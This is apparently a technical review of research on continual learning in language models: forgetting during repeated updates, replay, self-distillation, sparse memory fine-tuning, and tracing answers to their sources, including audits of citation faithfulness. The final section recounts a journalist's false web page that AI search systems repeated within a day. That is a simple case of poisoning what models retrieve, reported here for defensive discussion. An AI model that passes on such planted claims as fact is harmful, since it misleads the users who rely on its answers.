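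The last column also casts doubt on how much reuse the store allows. Hovagimian reports that the store cut calls to the teacher by 57%, but that figure comes from asking the same 250 questions again. When the questions were all different, the system rarely or never found a suitable article. Users who ask about a narrow subject would probably see more reuse, and a looser standard for a match also increased it.

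In Evolve's comparison with RAG, retrieving whole articles gave scores about 5 to 9 points higher than retrieving 500-character fragments of the same teacher-written articles. This is evidence about how to divide up text, but it doesn't show whether Evolve beats a RAG system that searches original documents.

Relying on the store can also override correct knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the small model scored 70.4% alone and 66.8% when it had to answer only from the articles.

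None of the tests examined the expiry dates or used questions about events after the teacher's cutoff. The study describes no search tool for the teacher, which seems to write from its parametric knowledge. A teacher with a June 2026 cutoff would write that Gridleaf fills blank cells with zero, and would probably write the same thing again when that article expired. To keep up with new releases, the teacher would need to search for the release notes before writing.

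## Measurements of forgetting over repeated updates

An update loop has to train the same model repeatedly as news arrives. Each run can make the model forget facts from earlier runs and from its original training, and can weaken general skills such as arithmetic. In the RING study, a fully fine-tuned model lost more than half its accuracy as new batches of articles arrived. Three other studies from 2026 reached very different results. In one, a model lost almost all the new facts it had learned, while in another, updating improved the models' answers about the past.

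### Twenty invented facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained new LoRA matrices and merged them into the model's weights. Before this training, the model answered only 4% of the test questions correctly without the facts, so it could rarely guess them, and 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt.

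The researchers compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two formats. The other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, question-answer pairs, a consequence of the fact and a contrast with what people normally expect.

Some test questions asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the right conclusion (no, the cold would melt it), while lenient marking also accepted a statement of the fact. Immediately after training on repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient than strict marking, so they could often recite a fact they couldn't use. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Repeating the statement for eight times as many steps did not help the model use the fact.

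After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked about the first 19 again.

| Training for every fact | Strict accuracy on the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| SFT on repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| SFT on varied examples | 46% |

In the three distillation runs, the teacher was the current model with the new fact in its prompt. Off-policy distillation trains the student on answers the teacher generated in advance. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers, and the teacher provides probabilities for each next token. Forward KL gives most weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, and reverse KL to tokens to which the student does.

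On a second set of invented facts, SFT scored 2.9% with repeated statements and 36.8% with varied examples. The benefit of varied examples therefore seems reliable, though the exact scores depend on the facts.

Even the best model, which was trained on varied examples, scored about 46% from its weights on questions that required using a fact. The same model scored 77% when the researchers put the relevant fact in its prompt.

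### Why the later training data mattered most

In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, then ten more, and tested it on the first. They varied the data for the first fact and for the later ones separately, and repeated this for 24 different first facts.

| Data for the first fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
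| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by an average of 37.6 points, while using them for the first fact itself made no clear difference. A model taught about Gridleaf with varied examples could therefore still lose that knowledge if a later update about another library used less varied ones.

One likely reason is that repeating a statement changes the weights more. Training on one sentence 24 times pushes the weights in much the same direction each time, while the effects of varied examples partly cancel out. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for the size of the change, so some of the benefit of varied examples may come from smaller updates rather than from variety. They could separate these effects by stopping each run once the weights had moved a set distance.

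Training on repeated statements may also make the model give the latest fact regardless of the question. When a model trained this way answered every question about an earlier fact incorrectly, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact. For example, a user who asked how Gridleaf treats blank cells might be given a different library's defaults.

The researchers also tried O-LoRA, which penalizes new LoRA matrices that respond to the same directions in the model's activations as earlier ones. The penalty reduced this overlap by more than half, but accuracy was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit. The overlap was close to zero even without the penalty, so there was little to remove.

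The gap between a model's lenient and strict scores right after it is trained on the first fact might predict later forgetting. Across 15 combinations of data and training method, models with a larger gap tended to retain less after twenty facts (a correlation of −0.68). An update loop could therefore test the model with questions that require using a new fact, and improve the training data if the model can only repeat it.

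### Traces of forgotten facts

A model can fail to answer a question even though training on the fact still affects its probabilities. O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact before training, right after training and at the end of the sequence. With repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median of these cases, 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained.

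The 69% is the share of the gain in log-probability that remained, and a model can keep that much and still get the fact wrong. Suppose training raises the log-probability of "Gridleaf 4 treats blank cells as missing" from −30 to −10, and later updates lower it to −16.2. The sentence has kept 69% of its gain and is about a million times as likely as before training. But it is about 500 times less likely than at its peak, so the model can easily give another answer.

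The remaining gain in probability suggests that later training often hides a fact rather than erasing it. If so, a little more training on the fact might bring it back, and developers could not rely on later updates to remove a mistake. But the researchers did not show that the model could recover the forgotten answers. Some of the gain might also have another cause, since training on many short, invented statements might make any similar sentence more likely. Measuring the probability of invented facts that the model never trained on would show how much of the gain comes from learning the specific facts.

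The updates also damaged general skills. On 100 questions testing math, academic knowledge and the ability to follow a required format, the score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts, even with varied examples. This is a large drop for learning only twenty sentences, and it may explain some of the model's failures on earlier facts.

### Real changes from monthly copies of Wikipedia

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses real changes instead of invented facts, drawn from four copies of Wikipedia dated from November 20, 2025 to February 1, 2026. For each of the three intervals between copies, the researchers collected 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. They checked for forgetting with another 50 facts that stayed the same throughout.

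They call failure on this test "catastrophic memorizing", the counterpart of catastrophic forgetting. A model with this problem cannot replace an outdated belief while leaving the rest of its knowledge unchanged. In the Gridleaf case, it would either keep answering "zero" after an update about version 4, or learn "missing" and then give the wrong default for other libraries.

The researchers scored each short answer by its overlap with the reference:

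F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the answer that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of words in the reference that appear in the answer. If the reference is "missing" and the model answers "marked missing", P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The main test counts an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.5, so a reported score of 0.24 means that 24% of answers passed.

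The researchers applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B. One was ordinary SFT, and the table shows the other seven.

| Method | How it updates the model | Changed facts | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the prompt | 0.18 in the first interval, 0.24 in the last | Fell from 0.32 to 0.26 |
| ACE | Adds to written notes in the prompt | Improved, but less than GEPA | Fell, but less than GEPA |
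| SDFT | Self-distillation | Struggled to learn | Fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| SDPO | Preference training on the model's own answers | Struggled to learn | Fell, but less than SDFT |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning | Averaged 1.6 points above the original model | Did not fall as changed facts improved |
| Cartridges | Trains a stored prefix for the prompt | Averaged 0.8 points below the original model | Mostly preserved |
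| In-place TTT | Changes some weights temporarily for each input | Close to the original model | Mostly preserved |

The best score on changed facts was therefore only 0.24. SFT, SDFT, SDPO and GRPO each made just one pass through the 500 facts, in about 16 steps, while models in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments needed many passes to learn unknown facts. These scores are thus weak evidence of what each method could achieve.

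The test questions are another problem because GEPA chose its prompts by their scores on the 50 test changes. This gave it an advantage, since it could write some of the answers into the prompt. The paper lists the test changes separately from the 500 training changes, and if the two sets do not overlap, training could not have taught the model the answers to the test.

Many Wikipedia edits also did not reflect a change in the world, and some only reformatted an entry or reordered a list. In one test item, the expected answer for São Paulo's "twinned administrative body" was "Buenos Aires", although a city can have several twins.

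The researchers therefore revised the test to include only types of fact with a single, verifiable answer, used a language model to discard cosmetic edits, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. On the revised test, the harm to unchanged facts largely disappeared. Models trained with SFT or SDFT neither learned the changed facts nor forgot the unchanged ones. Models trained with SDPO or GRPO scored about 0.22 on changed facts in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

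The cleaner results support the idea that models can fail to replace old beliefs, but they provide little evidence that trying to replace them damages other knowledge. They also don't establish that GRPO is the best method, because its lead of about 0.05 on 50 questions is a difference of two or three answers.

### Continued pretraining on fresh web pages

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. The main dataset had 6 billion tokens. They then tested the models on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from Daily Oracle, a benchmark generated from daily news.

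The main measure was Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all possible answers. The F1 score for an answer such as "yes" is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of questions with the answer "yes" that the model gets right). Macro-F1 penalizes a model for favoring one answer. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers "yes" has 50% accuracy but a Macro-F1 of only 0.33.

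On average, Macro-F1 rose by 0.043 on questions about events after the cutoff and by 0.027 on questions about earlier events. Five of the six models improved on each set. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original models' scores, though the two OLMo2 models lost 6 or 7 points on a commonsense test.

Many answers changed from right to wrong, which these averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no questions whose answers changed in each direction.

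| Model | Before cutoff: became right | Before cutoff: became wrong | After cutoff: became right | After cutoff: became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0% | 12.3% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% | 10.4% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | 10.7% | 11.8% |

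Gemma-3-1B gained about 3,200 correct answers about events before its cutoff but lost about 2,000 others. Across 191 comparisons, which included different learning rates and LoRA settings, models that gained more correct answers also tended to lose more. Each additional correct answer came with about 0.6 newly wrong answers.

Some of the exact figures are uncertain. The percentages for OLMo2-7B imply that its accuracy on earlier events rose by 16.7 points, but the paper's accuracy table shows a rise of about 7 points.

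A changed answer also does not always mean that a model learned or forgot a fact. If a model guessed at random before and after an update, 25% of its yes-or-no answers would change from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. Most of the original models scored only 54% to 62% on these questions, so guessing probably caused many of the changes.

### How much of the gain was new knowledge

Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their last crawl, which the training data could not have included. Macro-F1 on these questions still rose by an average of 0.028, about two-thirds of the gain on the main post-cutoff questions. The researchers treat this as evidence that the models did not just memorize pages. But it also suggests that much of the main gain did not come from learning specific new events. It may have come from better general knowledge of recent years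 or less biased guessing, for example.

On yes-or-no questions about events after its cutoff, Gemma-3-1B's Macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, while its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. This suggests that much of the Macro-F1 gain came from less biased guessing, with a better balance between "yes" and "no".

The researchers also updated Llama-3.2-3B in three rounds, each with web pages from a successive half-year. Macro-F1 on questions from before the cutoff was 0.536 at the start and 0.535 at the end. A standard measure of forgetting, called backward transfer, compares each score right after training with the score at the end:

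BWT = [1/(K − 1)] Σₖ (R_K,k − R_k,k)

K is the number of rounds, R_k,k is the score on period k right after training on it, and R_K,k is the score on that period after the last round. The sum covers every round except the last. Here BWT is +0.002, so the later rounds caused essentially no net forgetting.

The score on questions from the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.566 after the first round, when the model had trained only on pages from the first half of 2024, and reached 0.589 after the third. Almost three-quarters of the gain therefore came before the model trained on any pages from 2025. The experiment shows that repeated training on web pages can be safe, but it is weaker evidence that such training teaches a model the news.

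### Why the three studies disagree

| | O'Neill and colleagues | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Öncel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 20 | 3 | 1, or 3 in the follow-up |
| Training data per update | One fact | 500 changed facts for most methods | Billions of tokens of web pages |
| Overlap with older data | None | Little or none for most methods | Large |
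| Old knowledge tested | Facts from earlier updates | Unchanged Wikipedia facts | News from before the cutoff |
| Type of answer | Written, with strict marking | Short and written | Yes or no, or multiple choice |

Overlap between crawls probably explains much of the difference. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in Öncel and colleagues' crawls were new, so training on fresh crawls repeated a lot of old material, much as deliberate replay would. O'Neill and colleagues' training data never repeated an earlier fact. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the revisited pages and training the models again. Öncel and colleagues argue that completely separating old and new text is impractical because most developers don't publish their original training data.

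Forgetting also depends on the size and breadth of the updates. Twenty-four training steps on one fact can distort a model more than a long run over many subjects. In the Wikipedia experiment, SFT on the cleaner data may have caused little forgetting because it barely changed the model. Öncel and colleagues found that both gains and losses grew with the learning rate, and that intermediate rates gave the best balance.

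The tests also measured different kinds of memory. A model may have been trained on thousands of documents about a major event, while O'Neill and colleagues' model learned each fact from a few examples. Newly learned facts are probably easier to lose. In *RAG or Learning?*, for example, the model lost only 12 of its 51 correct historical answers after LoRA training on recent facts.

Systems like ALAS are closer to O'Neill and colleagues' experiment than to training on a web crawl, because they train on a narrow set of facts and users need exact answers. But they usually train on many facts together, which should cause less damage than training on them one at a time.

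### Replay

Replay adds a second loss to the training:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the loss on the new data, L_replay is the loss on old data, and λ controls how much the old data count. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of L_replay. One is the ordinary next-token loss. The other is the KL divergence between the original and updated models' predictions on old text, which penalizes any change in those predictions.

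Developers without the original training data can have the model generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a text, and it wrote passages resembling its original training data. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while applying the KL penalty on these passages. The model learned Verilog, and its scores on tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

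The KL penalty worked equally well when computed on another model's public training data. Training on those data with the next-token loss made forgetting worse, possibly because the model had to learn unfamiliar text as well as Verilog.

Text that a model generates at random is less likely to protect a particular recent fact, such as one about Gridleaf, because few samples would mention it. An update loop should therefore save its old question-answer pairs and replay those too. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of replay in *In-Cell Learning*. Their method stores new facts through small adjustments to a compressed model's weights. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set of facts. Replaying samples from the earlier sets raised this to 84.8%.

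Even with replay, the model recalled only 31.0% of the 3,000 facts it had learned in successive updates, compared with 61.2% when it trained on all of them together. Without replay, it recalled only about a fifth as many as with joint training. Liu and colleagues consider joint training infeasible for a deployed system. But an update loop that saves its question-answer pairs can retrain the original model on all of them, although each update then takes longer than the last.

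The models also became worse at learning. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter model and replay, the score on each new set of facts, measured right after training on it, fell from 0.761 for the first set to 0.376 for the sixth. Some of this decline may be specific to the method, which leaves less room for changes after each update. But Marek and colleagues found that even with ordinary training and replay, small models that had trained on a lot of text for their size could not learn a new language well without forgetting some of the old one.

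Forgetting depends on which old data is replayed as well as how much. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that replaying one biography of every person caused less forgetting than replaying two biographies of half the people. This suggests that an update loop should include at least one question about every old fact before adding extra questions about a few of them.

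More replay usually means the model learns less new material. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the mix during training to replay more of whatever the model is forgetting. On legal text, the average loss on older tasks was 4.9 points with this system and 6.7 with a fixed 10% share of replay, and the model learned the new material equally well.

Replaying old data can even help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing general text into the fine-tuning data had the same effect as using 1.87 times as much training data for following instructions, 1.49 times as much for math, and only 1.09 times as much for code. These figures are based on the loss, so they don't show whether replay also helps a model learn individual facts.

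A system that stores each fact in a separate set of weights still needs replay. In *Cortex* (2026), each new fact gets its own small set of added weights, which then stays fixed, but later additions can still interfere because all the sets remain active. With replay of earlier queries, accuracy on the first 25 facts was 96.1% or 97.6% after the system learned 25 more, depending on how it stored them. This is far above the 46% in O'Neill and colleagues' test, but *Cortex* used direct and reworded questions about the facts, which did not require the model to apply them.

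### Self-distillation

SFT trains a model to copy answers that someone else wrote. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, keeps training closer to what the model already does. It is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the same model with an example answer or source text in its prompt. The loss is

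L(Θ) = average of log [p_student(y | x) / p_teacher(y | x, c)]

Here x is the question, c is the text only the teacher has, and y is an answer the student writes. This is the reverse KL divergence, which is the better choice in theory, but the researchers found that forward KL worked better in practice. For Gridleaf, if the student began its answer with "zero", the teacher would give "missing" a higher probability, which would correct the student at that point.

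Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which occurred after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's knowledge cutoff. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year, required the new facts but did not mention them.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining | 9% | 7% |
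| SFT | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in prompt | 91% | 100% |

SDFT worked almost as well as giving the model the right article, which makes this one of the strongest results for training on post-cutoff facts. But the researchers did not test whether the model still knew about the disasters after further updates. They measured forgetting in a model that learned three skills in turn: answering science questions, using software tools and medical reasoning. The model kept each skill as it learned the next when trained with SDFT, but its earlier skills declined quickly with SFT.

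O'Neill and colleagues tested the forgetting of facts more directly. On-policy distillation retained 27% to 31% of the earlier facts, more than off-policy distillation but less than SFT on varied examples. Model size may explain part of the difference, because a model has to understand the text in its prompt to be a good teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, and O'Neill and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model. Each of their teachers also carried any damage from the earlier updates.

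*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect less forgetting from self-distillation than from SFT. In its simplified account of how models learn to reason, self-distillation preserves the model's ability to produce earlier solutions, while SFT overwrites those that conflict with new training. Facts may behave differently, because an update to Gridleaf's default should replace the old answer for version 4 but preserve it for version 3. None of these studies tests whether a model can do both.

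### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Another approach changes only the weights that seem most specific to a new fact. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one feed-forward block in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer of a million slots. Each token uses only a few of these slots.

Some slots help with many kinds of text, so changing them could damage unrelated knowledge. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

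score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)]

Here c(i) is how often the new training examples use slot i, B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and bᵢ is how many of those batches use the slot. If B is 1,000, a slot used by every batch scores zero, while the logarithm is 4.6 for a slot used by only nine. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, usually 500 in the test of single facts.

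The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Its F1 score on Natural Questions, a separate set of questions, fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. These are relative declines from a low starting point, since versions of the ordinary model that had barely changed scored only about 0.14. Some of the trivia facts were not new, since those same versions scored 0.36 on them.

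Lin and colleagues trained the sparse method with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) but LoRA and full fine-tuning with AdamW, which affects the comparison. With SGD, LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot less than with AdamW but could not learn as many of the trivia facts. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method still forgot less than the other two when all three used AdamW.

Most existing models have no memory layers, so *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds them to a Qwen model of about half a billion parameters. Sparse memory finetuning raised the model's score on medical exam questions by 2.5 points, while two measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original model's scores. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the medical score more but caused clear forgetting. *Improving Sparse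 Memory Finetuning* (2026) also adds memory layers to existing models and reports little forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged the models' math skills.

Lin and colleagues argue that replay becomes impractical as a model gains experience, because the collection it must rehearse keeps growing. Sparse updates avoid that work, but Lin and colleagues tested them on a small model with at most 1,000 facts. Over many more updates, new facts would eventually have to share slots with older ones. Developers could combine the two methods by replaying only the older facts whose slots an update is about to change.

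## Tracing an answer to its source and correcting it

Any update can add a mistake as well as a fact. To remove a mistake, a developer has to find out where it came from, and users may want to check an answer before relying on it. Provenance can mean three different things here:

- A training record lists what the model trained on. It might show that a question-answer pair about blank cells came from the Gridleaf 4 release note.
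- A citation is a source that the system shows with its answer.
- Proof of support is evidence that the cited source backs up the answer.

ALAS keeps source information only in its training records, which store a web address and retrieval time with each example for audits and takedown requests. But the example that Atreja prints trains the model on a question and answer about Python's exception groups, and neither includes a web address. The model therefore cannot learn which page the fact came from. Users see no citation, so they have no cited page to check the answer against.

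*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related distinction. A corroborative attribution is any document that supports an answer, whichever model gave it, and is usually what someone checking a fact needs. A developer removing a false fact needs a contributive attribution, which has to come from the model's own training data.

### Audits of citations

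Models without search often invent references, at rates of 14% to 95% in earlier studies cited by *BizSage* (2026). When models can search, most of their links lead to real pages, so recent audits focus on whether those pages support the answer.

Two of the four studies examined AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions in September. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write research reports, and *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three agents on unsolved biomedical questions. All four studies relied mainly on language models to judge whether the cited sources supported the claims.

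| Audit | Systems | Sample | Supported by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | 98,020 claims | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions | 12,175 cited statements | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research agents using 14 models | 130 queries | 24% to 77%, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Three research agents | 4,649 citations | 37.4% fully, 46.7% partly |

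The first two results differ widely for the same product, partly because the questions were different. About half of the trending searches concerned sports, while the health questions averaged 44 words and often needed detailed advice. In one case, a parent got an overview with the instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

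The audits also applied different standards. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages cited anywhere in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used only the citations attached to each statement. Their classifier was also too strict. Human checkers disagreed with it on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those they found support it had missed. The corrected figure of 56.7% allows for this, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%. The figure also excludes factual statements with no citation, which made up a fifth of all the statements in the overviews.

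*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that such rates mean little without details of how the citations were checked. For example, cutting off the source text after a fixed length can make the share of unsupported citations look several times as high. The judges in *OpenBioRQ* read only titles and abstracts, so they could not confirm details that appear later in a paper, which probably explains some of the "partly supported" citations.

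The scores for research agents may be too low for similar reasons. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters when judging relevance, and may have done the same when judging support. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not have been meant to cover all of them. Their reported success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that they tested each model on about 30 of the 130 queries.

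Comparisons within the audit by Onweller and colleagues are more reliable. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The researchers then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

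Human judges have found similar problems. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants' answers about the news. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 31% of all the answers and 72% of Gemini's had sourcing problems.

### A correct answer with the wrong source

Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews for The New York Times with 4,326 searches, before and after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder, accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

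Agnoli and colleagues scored the quality of the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found almost no correlation (0.01) between that score and the share of supported statements. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

Gemini may answer largely from its weights, or it may write the answer first and then look for pages that match. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not test Gemini with retrieval turned off.

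With RAG, users can at least open the cited page and check the answer. If the system answers "missing, since version 4" and links to the Gridleaf 3 manual, a user can find the mistake in a minute.

### Training a model to cite from memory

A fine-tuned model could cite its sources if it learned where each fact came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100,000 synthetic documents containing facts about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the people's last names, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

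The researchers first continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the documents and their identifiers. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and name the right document, using only half of the documents. The loss for this second stage is

L(Θ) = −Σ [log P(r | z; Θ) + log P(c | r, z; Θ)]

where z is the question, r is the answer and c is the identifier. The first term trains the model to answer, and the second trains it to name a source for that answer.

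The test questions were about the other half of the documents. Putting the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. It therefore gave both the right answer and the right source about 42% of the time.

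Although this worked, the repeated identifiers added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative was to put the identifier only at the end of each document and train the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. That did less damage but made each answer longer.

The task was also simpler than citing real documents. Each fact appeared in only one document, every sentence followed a template, and the system restricted the model to existing identifiers.

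In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved to real documents and used their titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each section of text helped little. Their alternative, Active Indexing, generates two kinds of training example. One names a document and asks about its contents. The other combines passages from several documents into an answer that cites each one. For Gridleaf, the first might be "According to the Gridleaf 4 release note, what does `read` do with blank cells?" The second would give the fact and train the model to produce the note's title. Training in both directions matters because, as with the reversal curse, a model that learns to go from title to fact may not learn to go from fact to title.

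The table shows citation precision, the share of a model's citations that were right. The first two columns of results are for Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Documents | Titles added to the text | Active Indexing | GPT-4.1, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

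Active Indexing helped most where titles were hard to guess. Wikipedia titles are usually the names of people or things, so a model can often cite the right article by naming its subject. GPT-4.1's scores of zero are less informative because a language model had made up many of the web pages' titles for the experiment, and because GPT-4.1 could write any title, while the trained models had to choose from the list of existing titles.

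The invented documents most closely resemble what a model would learn in an update loop, because no model could have seen them before. Even with Active Indexing, about three-quarters of the citations were wrong, and only 31.9% of the answers were correct. The training data also grew from 390 million tokens to more than 3 billion. Precision was still rising at the largest amount of synthetic text the researchers tried, so more data would probably help.

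They also found that a model that has memorized a title often can't use it. In a test with only the invented documents, a model that had seen each text and title many times could name the title from the full text 74.6% of the time. When given a question and the answer it had given, it named the correct title 6.0% of the time. With Active Indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

An update loop could try this with little extra work by adding the source's title to some of its training answers. The model could then cite a source, but the title would come from its weights, like the passages that RING recalls, and could be wrong. A program would still have to fetch the page and check whether it supports the answer. Huang and colleagues found that citations from memory did better than RAG's when the search results were poor and worse when they were good. Combining the two generally worked best.

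### Matching an answer to the training text

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and searches its training data after it has answered. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is all public. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response of 458 tokens.

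The tool is this fast because it indexes the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word in the response, the tool looks up where the response from that word onward would fall in the list. The entries on either side share the most text with it, so one lookup is enough. The tool does this for every word at the same time.

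Most of the matches are common phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps those that would be least likely to occur by chance. It gives each matching span, made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the score

P(span) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

where p(t) is how often a token occurs in the training data. Long spans with rare words have the lowest scores. For a 458-token response, the tool keeps the 23 lowest-scoring spans, finds up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance.

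The researchers state that a match does not show that a document caused the response or supports it. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found the same words in several documents. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from others that worded it differently. Removing one document would probably not change the response. A matching document could also be unreliable or quote a claim in order to deny it.

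To show that a document d contributed to an answer y, a developer would have to compare two models, one trained with the document and one without it:

effect of d = log P(y | x; Θ with d) − log P(y | x; Θ without d)

where x is the question. A clearly positive effect means that training on the document made the answer more likely. Repeating the original training for each document would be absurdly expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect from the gradients instead, but Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for trillions of tokens. An update loop with a few hundred pairs and a small open-weight model could simply run the training again without the pairs from one page. It would need several runs of each version, because results vary by chance.

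Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in longer pieces of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first. An update loop rewords everything it reads, so a match would more often lead to one of the loop's question-answer pairs than to the original page. The training record would then link that pair to the page's web address.

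### One false page in both systems

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a nonexistent championship (eDiscovery Today, *He Set Out to Fool*, 2026). According to Futurism, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating his claims within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

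Suppose a company's RAG system had indexed this page. An employee who doubted an answer could follow the citation and see that the only evidence was Germain's own website. The company could then delete the page from the index and block the site, and the system would stop retrieving it. The company would also have to look for other pages that repeated the claim and any answers that the system had saved. Users of a public search engine cannot delete a page from its index, but they can tell an agent to ignore the site.

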